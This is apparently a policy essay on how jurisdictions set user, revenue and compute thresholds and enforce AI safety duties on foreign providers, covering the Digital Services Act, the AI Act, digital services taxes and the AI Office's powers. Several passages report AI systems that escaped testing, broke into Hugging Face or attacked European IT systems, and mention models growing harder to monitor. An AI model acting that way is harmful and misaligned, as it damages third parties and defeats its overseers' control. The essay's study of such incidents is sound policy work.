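Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice in November 2025. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists its grounds, including that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The company has also started to separate the two groups of users. The Commission's list now gives 74.5 million monthly users for Zalando's retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, which is well below the threshold.

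Applied to chatbots, the ruling would let a regulator count every user if the provider cannot separate those who searched from those who did not. That seems fair, because the provider controls the records. OpenAI can presumably tell when its model has run a search, so it could contest such a presumption. The drawback is that a company near the threshold of 45 million users gains from splitting its product into parts that each fall below it.

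People without accounts are also difficult to count because a platform may record their visits rather than the number of visitors. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users in the Union and 132.5 million logged-out "site visits", but one person may visit thirty times in a month. The logged-in users alone put LinkedIn 200,000 over the threshold. Pinsent Masons reported that Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained about this sort of difference, saying the Commission had judged his company on visitors and others on users. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot that people can use without an account.

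Some people use a service only through another company's product. *European Commission provides non-binding guidance* (Radel-Cormann, 2023) explains that the Act's preamble excludes incidental use through a link or a search index. Reading ChatGPT's summary of a Reddit discussion, for example, does not make someone a Reddit user. The case is harder when Apple's assistant, Siri, passes an iPhone owner's question to ChatGPT. The Act defines a search engine's active user by what that person sees on the search engine's own interface, but the iPhone owner sees the OpenAI model's answer on Apple's interface. On a strict reading, she does not count as an active user. If more people use models built into phones, browsers and office software, the official figures could fall while actual use rises.

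### Checking the company's figures

Providers count their own users and have an interest in the result. The Commission's list marks most figures as reported by the provider, and the Commission reserves the right to question the method. It can also reach its own conclusion, as it did for Pornhub, whose entry reads "above 45" (million users).

The Commission's use of outside data has gone less smoothly. It charges designated services a yearly supervision fee that depends partly on their number of users. For 2023 it calculated those numbers using a common method that relied on data from third-party firms. Meta and TikTok sued, and the General Court annulled the fee decisions in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel judgment for Meta. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court reasoned that the counting method was an essential part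 of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The General Court left the fees in place provisionally. It did not settle the companies' main complaint, which Tar and Newman's *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (2025) describes as whether outside data is a fair measure of users at all.

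The rulings were about fees, but the Act also allows the Commission to set a binding method, by delegated act, for counting users toward the 45 million threshold. The guidance it issued in 2023 is not binding. A country drafting a threshold for AI services would avoid much of this litigation by putting the counting method in the legislation, including what happens when a provider's records are inadequate.

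Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing among other things that singling out services by size breached the principle of equal treatment. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the judges found the distinction "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", because a platform with more than 45 million users may expose a great many people to illegal content. This lenient test leaves legislators free to set a threshold by number of users even if another measure would track the danger better. Both Amazon and the Commission have appealed, although the Commission won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission objects that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of the Act's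 provisions in this way.

### A service just over the line

Roblox, an American games platform popular with children, joined the list on the same day as ChatGPT with 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above the threshold. If more than one in 29 of those users were a duplicate, such as a child's second account, the true number would be under 45 million. Roblox would then have avoided designation, at least for the time being, even though the risk to children would have been the same.

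A lot of money can depend on such a small margin. Verfassungsblog quotes estimates of one large platform's compliance costs that range from $150 million (by the research centre of a technology industry association) to €260 million a year (by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). A company expecting costs on that scale would look hard for duplicates and bots to remove from its user count.

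Any threshold will put some services, such as Roblox, on one side and very similar services on the other. A service must stay below 45 million users for a full year before it stops being covered, which at least prevents companies from moving in and out of coverage with the school holidays. But legislators could have made the jump in duties at the threshold smaller by phasing the duties in, as tax law often does. A British tax on foreign technology companies is an example.

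### Counting revenue: digital services taxes

A digital services tax applies to the revenue that large digital companies earn from users in the taxing country. It addresses a problem much like the one a safety regulator faces. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. A search company can earn hundreds of millions of pounds from people in Britain while booking most of the profit elsewhere. Several governments responded by taxing the revenue directly, wherever the company was based, and the United States has threatened to retaliate with tariffs.

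In 2018 the British Treasury argued that a country should be able to tax part of the income from some digital services because users there help to create what the companies sell. People who write reviews attract other customers, and people who click on search results provide data on which ones were useful. Critics reply that customers have always been valuable to businesses without giving their governments a claim on foreign profits, and that users already receive a free service in exchange. They also point out that the companies' customers can end up paying the tax. In 2020 Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 per cent, the rate of the new tax, and Google added a 2 per cent charge to advertisements shown in Britain.

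The Treasury's argument applies fairly well to chatbots, because OpenAI may use people's conversations to develop its services unless they opt out. But a safety regulator does not need that argument, because a child in Lisbon should be protected from a badly designed chatbot whether or not her conversations improve the next version. Digital services taxes are more useful to a regulator for their working method of assigning part of a global business to one country.

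Britain's tax, introduced in April 2020, applies to search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. A corporate group pays only if its worldwide revenue from these activities is more than £500 million a year and more than £25 million of that comes from British users. A user counts as British if it is reasonable to assume they are normally in the country, which companies can work out from delivery addresses, payment details or internet addresses. If an advertiser in Ohio pays to reach people in Leeds, the revenue counts as British. Marketplace revenue counts if either the buyer or the seller is in Britain.

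The rate is 2 per cent, and the first £25 million of British revenue is exempt. A group with £100 million of revenue from British users therefore pays 2 per cent of £75 million, which is £1.5 million. A group with £26 million pays £20,000. Because of the exemption, a company just above the floor owes very little, so it has no reason to spend heavily on staying below it.

In 2019, France set a 3 per cent tax on revenue from targeted advertising and from online intermediaries, such as marketplaces. It applies to companies whose taxable revenue exceeds both €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. A company calculates its French advertising revenue by multiplying its worldwide advertising revenue by the share of its advertisements that people in France saw. If it earned €1 billion and 5 per cent of the advertisements were seen in France, its French revenue is €50 million and it owes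 €1.5 million. A company above both thresholds pays on all its taxable French revenue, including the first €25 million, so the minimum bill is about €750,000.

Neither country wrote its tax with chatbots in mind, and most of what providers earn probably falls outside both taxes. A British bank that pays to build its customer assistant on a foreign model is not buying search, social media or a marketplace. Subscriptions are less clear, because British law taxes all revenue connected with a search engine, which could include a monthly fee, but does not say whether a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine. The Commission's decision about ChatGPT does not bind the British tax authority, though it makes it easier to argue that such a chatbot is one. Even if the tax applied, a provider that is losing money could choose an alternative calculation, meant for groups with low profit margins,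 and owe nothing.

Advertising is the part most likely to be taxed. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI at first selected them based on the conversation's topic, the user's general location and device type. Advertisements chosen from what a user has just typed look very much like the targeted advertising that France taxes once a provider earns enough from it to pass the revenue thresholds.

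### Other places to draw the line

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a foreign AI company without a Korean address to appoint a local representative if it met any one of three thresholds in the previous year: an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months, total revenue of one trillion won, or revenue from AI services of 10 billion won. A million daily users is about 2 per cent of the population. This figure isn't directly comparable with the EU's 10 per cent, which counts monthly users, because many people open a chatbot only once or twice a month and so are missed by most daily counts. A large provider can meet the total revenue threshold with few Korean users. Meeting any of the three triggers only the duty to appoint a representative. Korea's separate safety duties for the most powerful systems start at 10^26 operations of training.

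California's SB 942 requires providers to help people detect AI-generated images, video and audio. It covers systems that have a million monthly users anywhere in the world and are publicly accessible in the state. A chatbot with 1.2 million users in Indonesia and 40 in California appears to be covered. The threshold therefore measures a company's overall size, and the only local test is whether the system is available in California. SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models, has no user threshold. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The US law on TikTok also uses a threshold of a million monthly users, to determine which foreign-controlled apps it can cover.

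The EU's AI Act considers both training computation and number of users when classifying models. If a model's training exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, its provider may try to show that the model does not belong in the most heavily regulated class. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, training data, abilities and reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. It also lists the number of registered end-users as a criterion but sets no figure.

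Counting businesses captures some of the use that a provider's own user count misses, but each business counts once, so a bank with two million customers adds no more to the total than a two-person design studio.

China has proposed much lower thresholds for companion services, meaning chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would require a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly figure is less than 0.01 per cent of China's population. A low threshold makes sense for these services because the harm depends on how attached each user becomes, so even a small service can seriously harm some of its users.

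Suppose a Canadian company called Larch runs a chatbot with 150 million monthly users worldwide. Of these, 50 million are in the EU, and 38 million of those EU users use its search feature. In addition, 14,000 European firms have registered to build on its model. Larch earns £900 million a year, including £100 million from British users, almost all of it from subscriptions. A local partner runs a companion app on Larch's model in China.

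| Rule | What triggers it | Larch's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | 38 million for search, 50 million in all | Outside, unless the Commission counts people who only chat |
| EU AI Act, most regulated class | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision using Annex XIII | 8 × 10^24 operations, 14,000 business users | No presumption from computation, but the Commission could still designate the model |
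| UK digital services tax | £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users, from taxable activities | £900 million and £100 million | Up to £1.5 million if the chatbot is a search engine, otherwise nothing |
| French digital services tax | €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France, from taxable services | €60 million from advertising worldwide | Nothing |
| South Korea, local representative | One million daily users in Korea, or one of the revenue tests | 700,000 daily users, total revenue well over one trillion won | Must appoint one |
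| California, SB 942 | More than one million monthly users, with access in California | 150 million worldwide | Covered |
| China, draft rules on companion services | One million registered or 100,000 monthly users | 150,000 monthly users of the partner's app | The partner needs a security assessment |

Larch would have to appoint a representative in Korea because of its turnover, but its 50 million European users might not be enough to bring it under the EU's strictest duties for online services. Its training run falls below the 10^25 threshold, but its model could give bad medical advice to all 50 million users. Training computation is therefore a better test for duties on the model than for duties on the service. Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can afford, but a revenue test would miss a free chatbot with a large audience and no income.

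A smaller country can't use the EU's threshold of 45 million users, but it could copy the proportion, which is 10% of the population. A country of one million people would then set its threshold at 100,000, and a chatbot with 400,000 users there would have four times that number. The proportion is a reasonable measure of how much a service matters to the country. But a risk assessment costs about as much to write for 100,000 people as for 45 million, and a provider that has to write a separate one for each of fifty small countries may decide that some of them are not worth the expense. The country could reduce that cost by accepting the assessment that a designated service already prepares for the EU, and asking only for what is missing about its own language and users. It would still need its own threshold for services that are popular there but little known in Europe.

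## Which safety duties local users can justify

A country where 400,000 people use a foreign chatbot could require the provider to do something as small as show a suicide helpline in the local language, or as large as stop training its next model. Those users strongly justify a duty when the harm it addresses reaches residents through the service and the provider can comply in that country alone. They are a weaker justification for duties on the underlying model, and weaker still for duties on the provider's internal work with models that nobody outside the company can use.

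### Duties on the service

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a designated service to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks in the Union that come from its design or use. The company must also assess these risks before it launches a feature that could greatly change them. It has to consider regional and linguistic differences, so OpenAI might test whether ChatGPT recognises a suicidal message in Finnish as reliably as in English, or whether it gives Hungarian voters the correct election date.

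The Act also names risks to media pluralism. A chatbot that summarises a newspaper's report may keep readers from visiting the newspaper's site, so Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the Act to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites.

Under Article 35 the company must then reduce the risks it has found. The article suggests measures, such as changing the interface or protecting children better, but largely leaves the choice to the company. A chatbot provider could check users' ages or filter out instructions for self-harm before they reach the screen, and it could do either for European users only.

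Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a regulator request internal data to study risks in the Union and judge whether the company's measures work. It also lets a wider group, including researchers at non-profit organisations, collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. This public access is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, where anyone can read millions of posts. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so researchers without special access will mainly be able to ask it questions and record the answers. Vetted researchers could request real conversations, but these may include medical histories and confessions, and OpenAI will have good reasons to resist handing them over.

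A service duty can lead to a change in the model. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that an Article 34 assessment can extend back to the training data. Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with users who believe their neighbours are spying on them. The provider could give the model an extra instruction whenever the user is in Europe, or it could retrain the model. Retraining might work better, and it would also change the answers users get in Canada. The Act does not require retraining, so the wider change would be the provider's choice. The duty would still rest on harm to European users.

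### Duties on the model

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, though open-source models are exempt from some of its duties. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must keep technical documentation ready for regulators and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

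Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's most heavily regulated class. Providers must evaluate these models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also deal with risks "at Union level" that may come from a model's development, release or use, as worded in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

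Neither article specifies how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details for companies that choose to sign it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a framework that divides risks into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier needs. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

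During development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it makes a full assessment that must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. The company sends an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of completing it.

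A provider can do very little of this for Europe alone. EU law lets a French newspaper reserve its articles against use in training. A provider that respects the reservation leaves those articles out of its training data, so unless it trains a separate model for Europe, users in Brazil also get a model trained without them. Safety testing is even harder to limit to one region, because if a test finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the model can do so in every country.

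Keeping the model out of Europe in response to such a result would protect Europeans much less than an age check protects French children, because someone in another country could use the model to make the pathogen, and the infection could spread to Europe. The useful responses are to train the dangerous ability out of the model, put safeguards on it in every country, or not release it at all, and each affects users outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter could shape what governments around the world expect of advanced developers.

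How much one country's safety rule should worry other countries depends on what it requires. A duty to test the model and report the results costs the provider money, but users elsewhere, such as in Brazil, lose nothing and may be safer. A duty to make the model refuse advanced chemistry questions could take a useful tool away from a Brazilian chemist. A country with a modest number of users therefore has a better case for requiring evidence about a model than for requiring changes to it.

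Some testing does depend on the country. Safeguards trained mainly in English may fail more often in Maltese, and a provider with few Maltese customers has little reason to check. Malta's users are a good reason to ask for a test in Maltese, even though it tests the model itself.

### Who has accepted the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. No change in any of their positions had been reported by early December.

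Companies that refuse to sign a code still have to obey the Act. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and can expect more questions than signatories get. Signing does not prove compliance, though the Commission may consider a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the Union, but the Act does not define what that would mean for non-signatories.

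A large European audience does not seem to make a company sign the Code. Meta has not signed, though its social networks have hundreds of millions of European users, while several of the small companies that have signed are little known even in Europe. The Code may not have required a company like OpenAI to change direction much. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI matched its safety and security work to the Code shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine it.

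### When the danger does not follow the users

The main objection to using a country's user base to justify safety rules is that the worst dangers have little to do with how many people use a model. A threshold based on user numbers would miss a laboratory that has no customers in Portugal but loses control of a model that then attacks Portuguese hospitals. It would cover a homework helper with 60 million European users, even if it runs on a small model whose most serious fault is getting historical dates wrong.

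AI systems have already harmed people who do not use them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, in what OpenAI called an unprecedented security incident. The break-in did not depend on anyone at Hugging Face using ChatGPT. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three policy organisations say that AI systems have also attacked European IT systems in incidents where their developers lost control.

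The objection is weaker in the homework helper's case than it looks. If the Digital Services Act covers the service, it imposes duties on matters such as the treatment of children, and 60 million users are a good reason to check those matters. Article 55 probably would not apply, because the model is small.

The AI Act addresses much of the rest of the problem by using a different trigger. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers models that have a significant impact on the EU market "due to their reach", or due to foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security or society as a whole. A model with few users can therefore qualify. The law firm Steptoe explains that the threshold of 10^25 operations is a proxy for abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission says that a model's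 autonomy, or its ability to use other software, can be decisive when it designates a model below that threshold.

Training computation indicates a model's danger better than popularity does, but imperfectly. A developer can get strong abilities from a smaller training run, for example by training on a larger model's answers. The trigger also works only once the model is on the EU market in some form, so it still misses laboratories with no European customers.

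Portugal could rely instead on the effects doctrine, because the harm would happen there. But it could not enforce its claim against a company that has no business there to fine or block.

A more persuasive reply is that a government can justify a rule by the danger to residents, whether or not they use the model, and rely on users only for leverage over the provider. The EU has regulated oil tankers on this basis. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, an old single-hull tanker, sank off Spain and covered the coast in heavy fuel oil. The EU responded in 2003 by closing its ports to single-hull tankers carrying such oil, whatever flag they flew. The rule was meant to protect the coast, and shipowners obeyed it because they wanted to use the ports.

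The tanker rule also had the weakness the objection predicts. The *Prestige* had been passing Spain on its way to Asia, and the ban did not affect ships that never entered an EU port. Governments closed most of that gap through the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, which adopted worldwide restrictions on single-hull tankers in December 2003. Control over access to its ports probably gave the EU leverage in those talks, and a large base of AI users could give a country similar leverage.

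Under this reply, a country must show that a dangerous ability endangers its residents and that the rule would reduce the danger, but not that the ability harms its 400,000 users in particular. It should also keep the rule connected to what the provider sells there. Requiring a safety test before a model goes on sale has a direct connection. The connection is weaker if the country closes its market because of a different model that the provider has never offered to anyone.

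### Conduct that residents never see

The EU already regulates some of what foreign providers do in their home countries. If a company sells a systemic-risk model in the EU, Article 55 requires it to protect the model and its hardware against theft, even when the hardware is in Texas. This duty is clearly connected to the European market, because thieves would be stealing the same model that Europeans pay to use. The same duty is much harder to justify for a model that the company has never sold.

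Companies often use a new model themselves before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. He also cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests advanced models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. During that period, before the model has any customers, thieves could copy it or an agent built on it could get out of control. A duty to test a model before staff start using it would address those risks, and the testing could not benefit only one country.

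A duty to pause training has the least connection with local users, and the AI Act does not expressly provide for one. The closest equivalent is in the Code, whose signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. In principle, this commitment could require a foreign company to stop a training run. But the company judges the risk itself, at least in the first instance, and the commitment applies only to signatories. The open letter that Uuk summarises objects that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about computation and test results.

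Governments have mostly pursued duties of this kind through pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the EU's Code. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising to build shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA said the call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

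The country with 400,000 users would have a poor argument for ordering a pause. If the next model could cause a catastrophe, a neighbouring country with no users would be in as much danger and have as good a claim to protection. That is a reason for governments to act together, and Henna Virkkunen is raising the matter for the EU in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A demand for information is easier to defend. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Both companies sell models in Europe, so their customers there are entitled to know whether the same safeguards protect the models they use.

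### A stronger model kept in-house

Suppose Larch, the Canadian company with 50 million European users, has two new models. Larch 2 took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and the company sells access to it in Europe. Larch 3 took ten times as many, and only Larch's staff can use it.

Larch 2 is on the EU market and above the computation threshold, so Larch must meet the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53 and the testing, reporting and security duties of Article 55. Under Article 50, the chatbot must also tell people they are talking to an AI system. The strictest duties of the Digital Services Act depend on whether Larch has 45 million users of the kind the Act counts. If it does, its risk assessment will cover the service that Europeans use, which does not include Larch 3.

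As Pistillo acknowledges, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to Larch 3. This may depend on where Larch's staff work and what they do with the model.

| How Larch uses Larch 3 | Provision of the AI Act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests it in Canada | Article 2(8) | Outside the Act |
| Gives it to staff in Toronto, who keep the results in Canada | Nothing in Article 2(1) clearly fits | Outside the Act |
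| Gives it to staff in Toronto, who send the results to colleagues in Dublin | Article 2(1)(c) | The Act may cover the system, but few duties follow |
| Gives it to engineers in Dublin as a coding tool | Article 2(1)(a) and (b), with recital 97 | Articles 53 and 55 arguably apply |
| Builds and uses it only for scientific research | Article 2(6) | Outside the Act |
| Sells access to it in Europe | Article 2(1)(a) | Articles 53 and 55 apply |

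The Dublin engineers matter because the Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". A coding tool built on Larch 3 would be such a system. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The provider of Larch 3 could therefore have every duty in Article 55 even if the model had no customers.

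There are good arguments against treating internal use as "placing on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes the narrower view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, not those still in research or development. Pistillo concedes that counting internal use stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. Recital 97 also exempts a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. Larch could claim this exemption if its Dublin staff used Larch 3 to sort invoices, but less easily if they used it to write the software that its European customers rely on.

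If Toronto only sends results to Dublin, the Act may cover the system that produced them, but that achieves little. The Act's duties for systems depend mainly on what a system is for, and an internal coding tool would probably carry few. The duties that would help with a dangerous model are in Article 55, which applies to models on the market.

Larch might also claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads that exemption narrowly, as covering only models that a company builds and uses solely for science. He separates science from product development by borrowing from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on a product. On that reading, the exemption would cover a model deliberately given a hidden flaw to study whether safety training removes it, but not a model that helps Larch design its next commercial system.

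If Larch had signed the Code, the AI Office would still learn something about Larch 3. Larch's framework would have to take account of the models it is developing and using as well as those it sells. Its report on Larch 2 would also have to describe how it plans to develop that model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. The EU's leverage over Larch 3 would then come through Larch 2 and its paying customers.

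A company's home government can regulate its internal use of models much more simply. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, even if no one outside the company can use them. California has no such authority over a company in Toronto. If Canada has no similar law and Larch keeps Larch 3 away from its Dublin office, Larch could use its most powerful model for years without any government requiring a safety test.

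## Representatives, information demands and fines

A regulator that wants safety tests from a foreign company first has to deliver the request. The company can deny having seen an email, and serving legal papers abroad can take months. Several laws therefore require a foreign provider to appoint a local representative, a person or firm inside the jurisdiction who answers to regulators on its behalf.

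### An address for the regulator

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Digital Services Act, the GDPR and South Korea's AI law have similar requirements, but they differ on who is liable.

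| Law | Who must appoint a representative | Who may serve | Who is liable for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 54 | Non-EU providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk | Any person or firm established in the EU | The provider |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Online intermediaries with no EU establishment | A person or firm in a member state where the company offers its service | The provider, and the representative too |
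| GDPR, Article 27 | Non-EU companies under Article 3(2), unless their data handling is occasional and low-risk | A person or firm in a member state where the people concerned are | The company; the representative only for a few duties of its own |
| South Korea's AI law | Foreign AI companies above a user or revenue threshold | Anyone with an address or business in Korea | The provider, including for its representative's failures |

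The Digital Services Act looks the toughest because it lets a regulator pursue a representative in the EU, although most representatives are small firms that provide the service for a fee, and few could pay a fine of tens of millions of euros. According to the GDPR's preamble, a representative should face enforcement proceedings if the company breaks the law. But European privacy regulators concluded in 2019 that the representative does not take on the company's liability, and the High Court in London agreed in 2021.

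Penalties for failing to appoint a representative also vary. In South Korea the maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year. In 2021 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Locatefamily.com, a site that publishes people's home addresses, €525,000 for having no EU representative. Such a fine may be hard to collect, because a company with nobody in Europe to receive it probably has no assets there to seize.

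DeepSeek had no EU representative when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Christakis and Raj (2026) record in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the company named one only in late May, nearly four months after Italy banned the service. The Greek privacy regulator, which had been investigating since February, reportedly ordered DeepSeek on 21 May to appoint a representative, and the company reportedly did so within a week.

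Earlier that month, the Berlin regulator had told DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its apps from German stores, and DeepSeek did neither. Keeping German data out of China could mean rebuilding the service, while hiring a representative, as the Greek order required, takes only a contract and a modest annual fee, and anyone can check whether the company has done it. The Greek case is therefore some evidence that a foreign provider will obey a narrow, checkable order, but the low cost of obeying may have mattered more.

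Christakis and Raj call the representative requirement an important enforcement lever. A representative gives a regulator somewhere to send its next demand, but does not make the provider comply. Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in January 2026, eight months after the company appointed a representative.

Companies have good reason to be wary of putting their own staff in a country. In 2021 Russia passed a law requiring foreign websites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open a local office. That September, Apple and Google removed an app made by supporters of opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials threatened the companies' employees in Russia with prosecution. The European laws carry less of this risk because a provider can hire an outside firm instead of stationing employees in the Union.

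### From documents to withdrawal

The AI Office gained three main powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as steps of increasing severity. Suppose a Polish hospital finds that an AI agent has broken into its patient records. The agent is built on Larch 2, the model that Larch, an invented Canadian company, sells in Europe.

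Under Article 91, the AI Office can order Larch to hand over documents, including records of its safety tests. If the documents leave the matter unclear, Article 92 lets the Office conduct its own evaluation of the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can demand access through an API or other means, and can ask for source code. It can also start an evaluation after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it.

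Article 93 then lets the Office require Larch to meet its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before using Article 92 or 93, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Larch could offer commitments at that stage, such as stricter limits on what agents can do, and the Commission could make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. A settlement could protect the hospital within months, while a court challenge to a decision could take years. But a vague commitment would leave the Office with little to enforce.

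According to the law firm WSGR, the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to continue them alongside its formal powers. Informal requests can be slow. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. At the time, the Office could not yet fine Anthropic for refusing.

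### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, says this title undersold them. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen would not say which companies had received them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of companies at more than thirty.

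The Commission then turned to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face break-in, and to Anthropic, which had said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk notes that one question was about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

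OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a withdrawal order under these powers.

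An investigation would face a legal difficulty, because both incidents happened during tests and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case would be strongest if the model that escaped, or a close variant of it, was already on sale in Europe. It would be much weaker for a model kept in-house, like Larch 3.

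The Office is also small. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, according to Soares, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is about one compliance official for each of the more than thirty companies answering its first requests, and many of those companies have large legal departments. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

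Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible for dangers such as cyberattacks, because few companies can build models that pose them. But it would leave the Office less time for a Greek newspaper's complaint that a small developer had ignored its copyright.

Information from insiders could make up for part of the shortage. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel through which people who work with providers can report violations, and another for companies that build products on the providers' models. An engineer in San Francisco, for example, can tell officials which test results to ask for.

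### How large the fines can be

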